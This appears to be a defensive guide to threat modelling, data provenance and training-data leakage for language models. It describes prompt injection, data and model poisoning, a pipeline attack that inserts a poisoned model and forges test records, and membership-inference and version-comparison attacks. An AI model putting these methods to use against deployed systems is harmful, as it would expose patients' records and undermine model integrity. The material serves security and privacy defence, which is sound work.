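A catalogue describes attacks, and the analyst decides which ones apply. MITRE ATLAS, run by an American non-profit, arranges techniques by their role in an attack, from initial research on the target to stealing data and causing damage. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues explain that an analyst takes one attack at a time and checks whether an adversary could complete every step against the system.

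This approach is good for examining a particular worry in detail. However, the analyst has to start again for each attack and has to know how each stage of the system works, which is difficult if a supplier trained the model. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues make these criticisms while proposing an alternative, but they recommend using the two approaches together. An analyst using the Intel method could take the attacks to compare with a product from a catalogue such as ATLAS.

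OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, runs a broader catalogue called the AI Exchange, with more than 300 pages of advice. Its *AI Security Overview* sorts threats by the asset they harm and where an attacker would strike. Under the confidentiality of training data, for example, it lists leaks from the development environment, disclosure in a model's answers, and membership inference (working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data). It also lists possible controls for each threat. Contributors update the catalogue continuously, so a threat model should record the date the analyst consulted it.

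The OWASP AI Exchange is particularly useful on suppliers. Its *Development-time threats* covers data, models and model hosting that an organisation obtains from suppliers, which can include its own departments. If the hospital's research unit passes letters to its IT department, the two should therefore keep provenance records as they would with an outside company. Recommended times to update these records include the arrival of a new training dataset and the release of a major model version.

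The AI Exchange also suggests recording who had access to each asset during its life. Of the methods here, this comes closest to listing what outsiders hold, although it does not show what they kept. The AI Exchange warns that records do not block anything by themselves. Somebody has to set up a check that uses them, such as one that stops a training run from starting if a dataset has no recorded origin.

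### A trial of three methods at one company

In July 2026, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues published one of the few trials of such methods on a working system, the small company's market-report system described earlier. Their literature search in June 2025 found 337 papers, of which they kept 137 after reading titles and abstracts, and eight after reading the full texts.

STRIDE-AI was among the eight, but the researchers preferred methods designed for generative AI. They chose ThreatFinderAI and two others. The AI-as-a-Service framework lists STRIDE threats for groups of assets such as data and models. ADMIn (Attacks on Dataset, Model and Input) lists attacks on each of these three targets.

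The researchers applied each method to the parts of the system that use a language model. They then compared the results with the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a separate and much shorter list of common security risks. One of the ten, weaknesses in embeddings, did not apply to this system. Of the other nine, ThreatFinderAI and ADMIn each covered four:

- prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads;
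- disclosure of sensitive information;
- poisoning of data or models;
- unbounded consumption, in which an attacker uses up computing resources.

The AI-as-a-Service framework covered the same risks except prompt injection. None of the three methods identified any supply-chain threats, although the company depends on language models from an outside provider. They also missed unsafe handling of the model's output, models with too much freedom to act, leaks of the developer's instructions, and misinformation.

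ThreatFinderAI's supply-chain result is surprising because the method draws on the OWASP AI Exchange, which now has extensive guidance on suppliers. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues point out that none of the three methods has diagram symbols for components such as third-party software libraries. An analyst who works through the diagram element by element will not consider a supplier that is missing from it.

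Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods on a six-point scale. ThreatFinderAI had the highest average rating on all seven questions, including the one about the effort that regular use would take. Participants asked for templates, a short training session and integration with their existing task-tracking software. However, they had only read a report on the results and had not applied the methods, so their effort ratings were guesses.

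The trial covered a single system, and the researchers assigned each threat to an OWASP category themselves. They measured whether a method found anything in a category, which does not show that it found every threat there or that the threats were realistic. The company does not train its own models, so the trial provides little evidence about retraining or shared training data. It did not include Intel's method, the LINDDUN extension or PriMod4AI, a tool that automates part of the analysis. The trial does give good reason to check suppliers separately when using any of the three methods.

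### Using a language model to find threats

*PriMod4AI* (Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to identify privacy threats. A person first describes each data flow, including its source, destination, sensitivity and stage in the system's life cycle. The software then searches two collections, one of LINDDUN's threats and one of attacks on AI models from about 30 publications, and gives the language model the seven most relevant passages along with the description. The model returns a list of threats with a reason for each.

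Savaliya and colleagues tested PriMod4AI on a face recognition system and a self-driving car system, using two language models, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1. They first compared its LINDDUN results with those of PILLAR, another language-model tool, after an analyst had removed PILLAR's irrelevant suggestions. When PILLAR found a type of threat in a data flow, PriMod4AI also found it there 78% to 85% of the time. The tools therefore give similar results, but this does not show that either is correct, and the researchers say they do not treat PILLAR's results as the right answer.

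No expert list existed for attacks on the AI models themselves, so the researchers measured how often the two language models agreed about which threats of both kinds were present. The language models agreed on 78% of judgements for face recognition and about 72% for the self-driving car.

These figures may be too high because the test for a match was lenient. It counted two threats as the same if more than a fifth of the distinct words in their two names appeared in both. "Model inversion", which means reconstructing training data, would therefore match "model extraction", which means copying the model.

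The paper also reports Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, as 0.75 and 0.69. These values are inconsistent with the other figures, because if two models agree on 78% of yes-or-no judgements, kappa can be at most about 0.58, and at 72% at most about 0.47.

The tool's results varied considerably with the language model. With GPT-OSS, it found nine kinds of attack on the AI model in the face recognition system and 11 in the self-driving car system. With Llama, it found five and seven. Without an expert list for comparison, nobody can tell whether Llama missed real threats or GPT-OSS added irrelevant ones. More capable language models are now available and may do better, but showing this would also require an expert list.

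Even perfect agreement would not prove accuracy, since both models were given the same passages and could miss the same threats. For now, a language model seems most useful for producing a first list of threats that an analyst checks and extends. It could also make a dynamic threat model easier to maintain, because after a change the team could rerun it on only the affected flows.

PriMod4AI also cannot consider a reuse of data that nobody has described. Because it examines each flow separately, it would probably miss a case like Alice's, in which the risk came from combining two releases.

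### Which method to use

No study has compared all these methods on the same system, so the recommendations below rest mainly on what each one covers.

| Main concern | Start with | Add |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | The LINDDUN extension | The Intel method, if outsiders can add to or change the data |
| Tampering | The Intel method | MITRE ATLAS or ThreatFinderAI, as a source of attacks |
| Third-party components | The OWASP AI Exchange's guidance on suppliers | The Intel method, for recording assumptions about what they supply |

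For personal data, the LINDDUN extension is the only option here that covers both consent and leakage between the organisations that build a model, so it is the best choice for the hospital's letters. If patients or outside clinics can submit letters, the hospital also needs the Intel method, because the extension does not cover poisoning.

For tampering, the Intel method shows how far an adversary's control extends through later models. A team that wants a ready-made tool could start with ThreatFinderAI, but would need to list its suppliers separately. STRIDE-AI is a reasonable alternative for conventional machine learning, such as a model that sorts post.

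The OWASP AI Exchange advises assigning responsibility for each third-party component separately, since one product may combine a supplier-run model with one the organisation has fine-tuned itself. If a supplier's model will learn from personal data, the team should also check the LINDDUN extension's routes between pre-training and fine-tuning parties.

A small team without time for two full methods could keep using STRIDE or LINDDUN, add datasets, models and suppliers to its diagram, and consult the OWASP AI Exchange about each. Teams can combine any of these methods with a more detailed way of tracing data, such as the 32-stage lifecycle model by Batzolis and colleagues.

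Changing methods later makes earlier and later threat models harder to compare, since some threats may appear only because the new method covers more. A team that switches should first apply the new method to the version it has already analysed, so that it can tell which new threats come from changes in the system and which come from the change of method.

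## Tracing where shared data has gone

Whichever method the analyst chooses, the first step is to list every copy of the shared data, every use of it and every artefact derived from it. For the hospital's discharge letters, the list includes the research partner's copy and model versions that nobody uses any more.

### What to record about each use

The inventory should have a row for each use rather than each dataset, because two uses of the same letters can have different purposes, recipients and risks. The example column below describes a hypothetical fine-tuning run.

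| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset version and hash | Exactly which data the team used | Cleaned letters, version 3, with its hash |
| Made from | Each direct source of the new artefact | Cleaned letters, version 3; the supplier's base model |
| Purpose | The agreed purpose, and where the agreement is | Drafting discharge letters, under the 2025 contract |
| Custodian | Who controls access to the data and changes to it | The hospital's records manager |
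| Recipient | Who received the data or the result, and when | The model developer, 4 March 2026 |
| Training run | The run's identifier and settings | Run 17 |
| Model version | The saved model that the run produced | Drafting model 2.1 |
| Who can query it | Everyone who can send it questions, including through other software | 400 doctors and the developer's support staff |
| Can the use be undone? | What undoing it would take | Only by retraining without the letters |

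A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing even one character almost always changes the hash, so a hash identifies the data more reliably than a version number, which can stay the same when somebody edits the file.

For training data from public sources, ETSI's standard also recommends recording the address and the date the data was collected. If someone later reports that a web page contained poisoned data, the developer can check whether and when they collected that page.

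Some fields do not apply to every use. Testing a model, for example, involves no training run. The analyst should write "none" in such cases and "unknown" where information is missing, because a blank could mean either. The analyst can also use the recipients and dates to start the list of what outsiders hold.

### Where to look for uses

People usually remember the main training run and forget smaller uses of the data. The lifecycle model that Batzolis and colleagues published in August 2026 can serve as a checklist. It divides the life of a language model system into 32 stages in four layers. The last column gives hypothetical examples.

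| Layer | Stages | Where the letters might be |
|---|---|---|
| Data (6) | Sourcing, preprocessing, versioning, annotation, synthetic data, provenance and integrity | On an annotation contractor's computer |
| Model (9) | Acquisition, pre-training, fine-tuning, preference training, optimisation, evaluation, packaging, signing, red teaming (attacking one's own model to find weaknesses) | In a reward model |
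| Distribution (5) | Registry, distribution, dependencies, updates, bills of materials and model provenance | In an old model version that customers can still download |
| Application (12) | Serving, inference (running the model), orchestration, vector store (for embeddings), retrieval, monitoring, output filtering, feedback collection, multi-model systems, input validation, agent permissions, decommissioning | In a monitoring log |

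Batzolis and colleagues start a new stage where there is a significant change in the possible attackers, what they could reach or how they would reach it. They therefore separate fine-tuning from preference training, which many other frameworks combine. The people best placed to corrupt the data in fine-tuning are those who prepare the example instructions and answers, while in preference training they are those who rank the model's answers or train the reward model.

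The inventory should separate them too, because a contractor who ranks answers may see passages from the letters without having access to the fine-tuning set.

The lifecycle model also has a feedback loop from the application layer to the data layer, through which an attacker's feedback can reach the training data. The loop has no stage of its own, and responsibility for it is split among feedback collection, data sourcing and the team that runs the pipeline. Each team could easily assume that another is keeping the record. The simplest remedy is to give every batch of logs or feedback its own row in that record before anyone trains on it.

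A small team can begin with the four layers and the three points where responsibility changes hands: when the data team passes data to the model developers, when the developers release a model, and when another organisation deploys it. At the first handover, the data team should supply provenance records and evidence of consent. Batzolis and colleagues point out that no outside body checks whether these are complete before training starts, so the hospital should check them itself, since gaps are much harder to repair afterwards.

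Batzolis and colleagues derived the stages from existing research and regulations, and have not yet tested whether using them helps analysts find more problems. The list is still a good prompt for interviews with each team.

### Reading a lineage graph

The "made from" field lets the analyst draw a lineage graph, in which each arrow runs from a source to something made from it. Here is one for the discharge letters:

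```
A (original letters) --> B (cleaned letters)

B --> C (model, version 1)
B --> D (retrieval store)
B --> E (test set)
B --> F (research partner's copy)

C and D --> G (chat log)
C and G --> H (model, version 2)
```

To find out what a bad record affects, the analyst starts where the problem arose and follows the arrows forward. If a clerk typed the wrong diagnosis into an original letter, the arrows lead from A to everything else, so all eight artefacts are suspect. If the cleaning software introduced the mistake, the original is sound and the other seven are suspect.

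Suppose instead that someone adds a fake letter directly to the retrieval store. The arrows lead from the store to the chat log and then to version 2 of the model. Version 1's weights are unaffected, although its answers may repeat the letter while it is in the store. Version 2 may have learned from the letter even though nobody trained it on the retrieval store, which would be easy to miss without the graph.

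The analyst can also work backwards from a model's output. If version 2 gives a strange answer, the possible sources are the chat log, version 1, the retrieval store, the cleaned letters and the originals, but not the research partner's copy.

If a patient's letter must be deleted, the forward search lists the places to check. An arrow shows only that the letter could have reached an artefact. The test set, for example, may contain only 200 letters, so the team also needs a list of the records in each dataset to tell whether this letter is among them. The hospital can then delete the letter from its own files and the retrieval store, search the chat log, and ask the research partner to delete its copy, but removing the letter's influence from the two models is much harder.

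This graph omits weaker influences, such as the test scores that helped the developer decide to release version 1. A wrong letter in the test set could have distorted those scores, so it may be worth using dotted lines to show these influences.

Published datasets can have far larger graphs. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) started from 83 popular datasets for training language models after pre-training. Its software used language models to trace the datasets' sources from their documentation, and found 430 datasets connected by 971 links. For each link, it recorded the source, how the new dataset used it, the supporting evidence and a level of confidence. People then checked the low-confidence links. An analyst who has to reconstruct old uses should record evidence and confidence in the same way.

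The graph revealed data that creators had included without realising. A dataset called Caco-1.3M contained about 38% of Omni-Math, a collection of mathematics problems for testing models, because its creators had used two other datasets that contained it. In another dataset, open-instruct-v1, about 46% of the entries were redundant because the dataset included the same source more than once. If a record entered a dataset by more than one route, deleting the copy from only one route would leave another in place.

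Comparing the text of two datasets can also reveal shared records, but it works badly once somebody has rewritten those records. A lineage link still connects a rewritten record to its source. This matters for the hospital because a chat log may contain paraphrases of the letters.

### Hashes, signatures and ledgers

An inventory is of little use if someone can alter the data or the entries unnoticed. Among other protections, the NSA guidance recommends that whoever compiles a dataset attach a hash to each raw item, and that anyone who downloads an item recalculate the hash and discard the item if the two differ. The check is particularly useful for datasets that are lists of web addresses, since the content at an address may have changed since someone compiled the list.

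A hash alone offers little protection against an attacker who can replace both the file and its published hash. A digital signature solves this problem as long as the signer's private key stays secret. The signer creates the signature with that key, and others check it with a matching public key. The guidance recommends that organisations sign the original data and that anyone who revises it sign their revision. It also recommends signature standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

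The guidance combines signatures with an append-only ledger, a record that people can add to but cannot alter without detection. Each lasting change to a data item creates a separate entry with the new version and a description of the change. Before each training run, software should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, the team should stop the run and audit the whole database.

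None of this shows that the data was sound to begin with. A signature on a letter is valid even if the clinician who signed it entered the wrong diagnosis, or if an attacker poisoned the letter before anyone signed it.

An append-only record can also conflict with a duty to delete. The NSA guidance accepts that organisations may need to remove older material. One solution is to keep the letters outside the ledger and record only identifiers and hashes in it. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement for bills of materials, so that an auditor can match a record to a dataset without the record exposing the data.

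### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists a product's components. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum contents for an AI bill of materials, in seven groups: the bill itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance.

Several entries in the bill help with tracing. It should give a hash of each model's files and name any earlier model that the developer fine-tuned. It should also describe how the system uses data, which may include whether the supplier logs users' inputs or trains on them. The dataset entries include provenance and sensitivity, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *US CISA G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026).

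A bill of materials mainly lists what went into one product, but the hospital wants to know where one dataset went. To find out, someone has to collect the bills for every product and search them for that dataset. The bills can therefore supply entries for the inventory but cannot replace it.

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file matches the one that produced the hash | Who made the file, or whether its contents are true |
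| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed the data, and nobody has changed it since | That the data was sound when they signed it |
| Append-only ledger | The recorded changes and their order | Copies and uses that nobody entered |
| AI bill of materials | What its author declared about the product | That the declaration is true or complete |
| Supplier's certification | The supplier has vouched for its data | That there is no tampering the supplier has failed to notice |

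Bills of materials can also look more complete than they are. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined bills generated for models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. The bills had all the required structure but limited information specific to AI. An assessor should therefore read the dataset entries, not just check that a bill exists.

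### How tracing goes wrong

Undocumented copies are probably the most common problem. Signs include a training job that reads from a folder missing from the inventory and a chatbot that still quotes a letter after the hospital has deleted it from every known store. Searching for files with matching hashes finds only exact copies. The NSA guidance suggests fuzzy matching, which tolerates small differences, for removing near-duplicates from training data. It can also help find copies that have been cleaned or reformatted.

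Missing documentation is also common among public models. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) looked for the training data of 152,246 models on Hugging Face. They could link only 39,942 (about 26%) to an identifiable dataset, even counting datasets listed for a model's ancestors.

A dataset may also carry the wrong licence, so the purpose field will be wrong too. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) audited 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular fine-tuning collections. On GitHub and Hugging Face, more than 70% of the licences were "unspecified". Of the Hugging Face licences they analysed, 66% were in a different category of permitted use from the one the dataset's author chose, often a more permissive one. By searching the original papers and repositories, the auditors reduced the unspecified share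 from more than 72% to 30%. The later journal version, *A large scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI*, reports error rates of more than 50%.

More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists. Jewitt and colleagues studied datasets, models and applications labelled with one of three permissive licences, which allow almost any use if the licence text and copyright notice stay with the work. They found that 96.5% of the datasets lacked the full licence text. When a dataset had both the text and the notice, only about 28% of the models trained on it kept the notice. Only about 6% of applications kept the notice from a properly documented model. Missing text leaves the legal position uncertain, although it does not prove that a use is forbidden. The analyst should find the terms at the original source and save a copy with the inventory.

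Attackers may forge records to hide their actions. Batzolis and colleagues describe an attacker who takes over the software that runs the training pipeline, inserts a poisoned model and alters the test records so that the model appears to have passed. One sign of forgery or error is a source dated later than the dataset supposedly made from it. Li and colleagues' software automatically rejects links between such a source and dataset. Keeping the ledger's signing keys away from the people who run the training pipeline also helps.

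Batzolis and colleagues warn that overly detailed provenance records may expose an organisation's infrastructure or help someone plan a targeted attack. Hashes can be revealing too. If the hospital published a hash for each letter, anyone with a copy of a letter could hash it and check whether it was in the dataset. The hospital could instead publish one hash for the whole dataset and keep the detailed list private.

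### When a supplier reveals nothing

Some suppliers will not say what data they trained their model on or what they do with customers' data. Under ETSI's standard, an organisation that deploys a poorly documented model must be able to justify its choice in writing. It must also assess the risks and introduce controls to reduce them. The NSA guidance suggests asking the supplier to certify that its training data contains no known compromised material, and being cautious about any model without this assurance.

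Customers can sometimes test whether a supplier is training on their data. Wang, Sun and Zhai (2024), in *Dye4AI*, describe a method similar to putting dye into a pipe to see where the water comes out:

1. The customer generates a sequence of eight numbers, each between 0 and 65,535, from a digital signature, so that they can later prove the sequence is theirs. Three random numbers go in front as a hint.
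2. The customer asks the model what comes next in the sequence, corrects it, and repeats the question until it gives the chosen number. They do this for each of the eight numbers, in many separate conversations.
3. Over the following weeks or months, the customer starts new conversations and asks the model to continue the sequence. It should only be able to do so if the supplier has trained it on the earlier conversations.

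Wang and colleagues tested the method on six open models, which they fine-tuned on about 52,000 ordinary examples and the marked conversations. With ten conversations per number, the marked data made up 0.15% of the total. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, still produced five of the eight numbers at the first attempt and seven within five attempts. The two weakest models produced none, but with 200 conversations per number they produced all eight within five attempts.

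A random guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching a particular number, so Wang and colleagues treat even one match as evidence of training. This is reasonable for a single guess, but their procedure makes seven guesses at each of eight numbers. If every guess were random, the chance of at least one match would be about 1 in 1,170, and a customer who repeated the test monthly for a year would have about a 1% chance of a false alarm. Requiring matches on two or more different numbers would be safer.

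A negative result is much weaker evidence, because a supplier that notices the strange sequences can remove them and train on everything else. Further training can also make the markers harder to detect. One model with 7 billion weights gave the right number in 46 of 56 attempts after five passes through data that included the marked conversations, but in only 3 of 56 after 15 more passes through ordinary data. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend testing frequently.

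The experiments did not include a commercial service, and the models were small by current standards. The method also assumes that the supplier fine-tunes on the conversations themselves, so it might not detect a supplier that only uses them for testing or passes them to another company. The hospital could run the test for several months before sending any real letters, because the markers contain no patient data. If the numbers never reappear, the hospital should still record the supplier's use of its data as "unknown".

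## Assessing leakage when the same records are trained on repeatedly

Once the inventory shows which models were trained on the discharge letters, the analyst has to judge what each model could reveal about them. This depends on how often the developer trained on a letter, how many versions of the model an adversary can compare, and whether the training method limited the influence of any one letter.

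### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

A model has memorised a record if its weights retain something specific to that record, not just patterns that many records share. Researchers define memorisation in several competing ways, and *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) observes that the choice of definition depends partly on whether the concern is copyright or personal data. For threat modelling, defining the risk by what an adversary can do is more practical.

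Extraction means getting a model to output text from its training data. In a common test, a researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training record and checks whether it continues with the next 50. The model may output those tokens only occasionally, so some tests instead estimate how many attempts an adversary would need.

In membership inference, the adversary already has a record, or a good guess at its contents, and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. The answer can be sensitive in itself. If a developer trained a model only on letters from a clinic for blood disorders, anyone who shows that Alice's letter was among them learns that she probably has a blood disorder.

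The attack works because a model usually predicts text it has trained on slightly better than similar text it has not seen. Some letters are easy to predict even if the model has not trained on them, because they consist of stock phrases. The strongest attacks therefore use reference models, which the adversary trains on similar data, some with the record and some without it. The adversary then measures how well the target model predicts the record and checks which group's results are closer.

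Researchers often summarise an attack's success as its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the attack scores a random training record higher than a random record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. An average like this can hide a few badly exposed people, so the analyst should also measure how many training records the attack finds while raising very few false alarms.

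Extraction and membership inference need separate tests, because an attacker can learn that a record was in the training data even if the model never reproduces it. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) took the 1,000 records that their attack rated most likely to be in one model's training data, and 713 of them were. Extracting even the easiest of those 713 would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

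### How repetition raises the risk

A record is easier to recover when a dataset contains several copies of it. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, planted the phrase "NASA used deadly carbon devices" in 20 million tokens of Reddit comments. They measured how much more probable the phrase became in a small language model, on a scale with a maximum of 5. Five copies gave a score of 0.23, 50 gave 3.04 and 500 gave 3.92. Copies that reached a dataset by different routes, like those in the lineage graphs described earlier, therefore affect leakage as well as deletion.

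Training for several epochs, or complete passes through the data, has a similar effect. Hayes and colleagues trained one model for one epoch on a full dataset and another for two epochs on half of it, so both processed the same amount of text. Their attack's AUC was 0.620 for the first model and 0.744 for the second. With a larger model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one epoch to 0.797 after ten.

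Retraining adds a further risk, because an adversary can compare the versions. Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, explain this using averages. Suppose a hospital reports that 1,000 patients stayed for an average of 5.000 days. A week later it adds one patient and reports an average of 5.020 days. Neither figure says much about anyone, but together they show that the new patient stayed for about 25 days:

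1,001 × 5.020 − 1,000 × 5.000 ≈ 25

A model is much more complicated than an average, but the same reasoning applies. Both versions of the model share most of their training data, so the differences between them point to whatever the developer added or removed. Removing a record can therefore expose it too.

### What an adversary can learn by comparing versions

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues built a search that extends a phrase one word at a time, keeping the candidates whose probability rose most between two versions of a model. They took a model trained on Reddit comments and retrained it on those comments plus 940 messages from a newsgroup about Middle Eastern politics. Given only the word "Turkey", the search ranked a phrase from the messages second, although the phrase appeared just six times in them. The same search on the new version alone did not place the phrase in its top 10,000.

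Adding harmless text to the update did not hide the planted phrase. The score hardly moved from 3.04 when the researchers enlarged the update with public comments and retrained from scratch. It fell from 3.27 to 0.26 when they added a round of training on public text after the model had trained on the planted phrase and before they produced the version that the adversary saw. This suggests that the version released straight after training on a batch of letters deserves the closest attention.

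The two versions need not come from the same developer. If the hospital fine-tunes a public model on its letters, the public model is the "before" version and anyone can download it.

Image and location classifiers (models that sort items into categories) leak this way too. In *Updates-Leak*, Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) sent the same 100 queries to a classifier before and after an update. When the update used a single new record, they worked out its category from the changes in the classifier's answers, and were right 96% of the time on photographs in ten categories. When it used 100 new records, they correctly named the most common category 29% of the time, against about 10% for guessing, and could reconstruct rough versions of the records. The attack needs data similar to the training set, so it would be easier for a rival hospital than for a stranger.

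Jagielski and colleagues measured how much access to the earlier version of a model improves membership inference. On pictures of clothing, when the update contained ten new records, membership inference was right 52% of the time with only the updated model and 79% with both versions. With 320 new records, accuracy with both versions fell to 70%. Small, frequent updates can therefore expose each record more than large, occasional ones.

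They also found that the risk rose when new data differed sharply from the old. For example, the first letters from a newly opened ward may be more exposed than another month of letters from an existing one. Training on the new records alone leaked more than training on old and new together when updates were small, but less when they were larger.

These experiments used models that are small by current standards. *Timing is Everything* (Fu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to larger language models and to records that are added and removed over time. The attack tracks how well successive versions of a model predict a record to infer when it entered and left the training data. Someone who knows when a patient's letters were in the training data may be able to work out when that patient was ill.

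The researchers simulated 40 updates to two Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights. When the attack identified a version as having trained on a record, it was right at least 95% of the time. It found between 75% and 92% of the versions that had trained on each record. The attack was weaker with access to fewer versions. On a much smaller model, its F1 score, which combines those two measures, fell from 90% with every version to 73% with half and 48% with a quarter.

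In their main experiments, Fu and colleagues tested only records that had been in the training data at some point. This is an important gap, because the results show how well the attack identifies when a record was used, but not how often it would wrongly flag a record as training data when the developer never used it.

An analyst can use these results to decide which model versions to treat as available to an adversary. These include old versions that users can still select and any weights that outsiders have copied. Withdrawing a version stops new queries to it, but an adversary who saved its answers about Alice's letter can still compare them with the next version's answers.

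### Records that a model seemed to forget

Fine-tuning can bring back records that a model has partly forgotten, a risk described in the LINDDUN extension. *The Janus Interface* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2023) showed that an adversary needs little to recover such records.

In one attack, the adversary already has a few genuine pairs of names and email addresses from the model's training data, fine-tunes the model on them, and then asks it for other people's addresses. The attack recovered up to 35% of the addresses from a version of GPT-2 trained on emails from the energy company Enron. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, a commercial model, it recovered nearly 70% of the target addresses using ten examples, for less than $20.

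The researchers examined GPT-2 to find out why. Most of its layers still represented the forgotten pairs in much the same way, and the main change was in the last layer. Fine-tuning on similar pairs largely restored that layer.

Some of the recovered addresses may have been good guesses. Company email addresses often follow a pattern, and ten examples could be enough to teach it. The attack recovered only about 2% of social security numbers in another dataset, which fits this explanation. But 2% of a large set is still a serious leak.

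More recent work supports the general point that models don't reliably forget training data. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) argues that a low rate of direct recovery shows neither that a model has deleted the information nor that it still stores it intact. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports that a test could still detect the order of a model's earlier training data after 70,000 further training steps. That test combined 40,000 passages, so it doesn't show that an adversary could detect any particular passage.

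A later training run on other data is therefore not a reason for the hospital to close a leakage threat. If outsiders can fine-tune the model, the analyst should test it before and after some fine-tuning.

### Large pre-training sets and small fine-tuning sets

An attacker often cannot tell whether a given record was in a large model's pre-training data. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, so that they could use one of the strongest known attacks. When they trained the target models in the usual way, with one pass through a suitably large dataset, the attack's AUC was always below 0.7. For the largest model it was 0.553, which is not much better than guessing.

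They also explain why some earlier studies reported better results, with AUCs of around 0.8. Those studies compared training text with text written after the model's training ended, so the attack may only have distinguished older text from newer text. A hospital that compared last year's letters with this year's could make the same mistake if it had changed its letter template in between.

Even when membership inference performs poorly on average, some records are more vulnerable than others. Hayes and colleagues found that longer records and those used late in training were often more vulnerable. They did not test the largest current models, because the attack requires training many similar ones. Their results are therefore a reason to give pre-training a lower priority when assessing membership inference, but not to ignore it.

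Fine-tuned models are different because the dataset is smaller, the developer may pass through it several times, the model is trained on it last, and the original model is often available for comparison. In *JUMP*, Jun and No (2026) attacked two fine-tuned diffusion language models, which fill in missing words in any order instead of generating text from left to right. The average AUCs were 0.90 and 0.94 with the original model for comparison, and 0.61 and 0.64 without it.

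Leakage also depends on the fine-tuning method. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the model's weights, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps them fixed and trains a small number of extra ones. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), an attack on GPT-2 detected 82.6% of training records after full fine-tuning and 1.5% after LoRA on the same data.

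Relying on LoRA alone would be risky, however, because Fu and colleagues used it for all their updates to the Llama models and their attack still worked well. The two studies used different models and measures, so they do not directly contradict each other. One plausible explanation for their different results is that a single LoRA update reveals little but a long series of them reveals much more.

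### Limiting the influence of each record

An analyst who finds a leak still has to work out how to prevent it. Bellemans, Liao and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked on the LINDDUN extension, point out in *The Right Tool for the Job* that the extension does not recommend a mitigation for any threat.

Differential privacy is the option with the clearest guarantee. At each training step, the usual method caps how much any one example can change the weights, then adds random noise to the combined change. The noise makes it hard to tell whether a particular example was in the training data.

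The formal definition compares two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that differ in one record. A training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

Including a record can make any result at most e^ε times more likely, apart from a small allowance, δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy.

Epsilon limits how far an adversary's odds can move. If δ is zero, the odds that a record was in the data can grow by at most a factor of e^ε. Suppose an employer thinks there is an even chance that Alice's letter was included. After seeing a model with an ε of 0.1, the employer's odds can rise to at most 1.1 to 1, or about 52.5%. With an ε of 5.2, they could reach 181 to 1, or more than 99%. If the employer had started with a 1 in 1,000 chance, the same ε would allow it to rise to about 15%. A real attack may achieve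 much less than these upper limits.

δ (delta) should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records, because a method that published each record outright with probability δ would satisfy the definition.

### Adding up the privacy cost of retraining

Each release that uses the same letters adds to what an adversary could learn. Composition is the rule for combining their privacy guarantees. Suppose the developer retrains the model on all the letters every week, with an ε of 0.1 each time. Simple addition gives a total ε of 52 × 0.1 = 5.2 for the year.

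Advanced composition can give a lower total for a long series of releases. It takes account of the fact that some releases will happen to push the adversary towards the right answer and others away from it. In return, it adds a further small allowance, δ′. For *k* retrainings, the formula is:

ε_total = ε × √(2*k* × ln(1/δ′)) + *k* × ε × (e^ε − 1)

With 52 retrainings and a δ′ of 0.00001, the first part is 3.46 and the second is 0.55, for a total of about 4.0. Any δ from the individual retrainings adds up separately. The last column of this table uses the lower of the two totals and, for simplicity, ignores δ.

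| Retrainings at ε = 0.1 | Simple addition | Advanced composition | Highest odds from an even start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 52 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 55 to 1 |
| 104 | 10.4 | 6.0 | 400 to 1 |

For 12 retrainings, the advanced formula gives a higher total than simple addition. With these settings, it gives a lower total only from the 29th retraining onward. Both totals are valid upper limits, so the analyst can use whichever is lower.

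A privacy accountant, which is software that tracks total privacy loss, can often find a tighter limit. Many accountants use Rényi differential privacy, which describes the whole spread of possible privacy losses and not just the worst case, then convert the total to ε and δ at the end. For the weekly example, a standard calculation of this type gives an ε of about 3.7. An accountant that uses the exact amount of noise in each run can often find an even tighter limit. Anyone reporting the total should name the accountant and its settings so that others can check the result.

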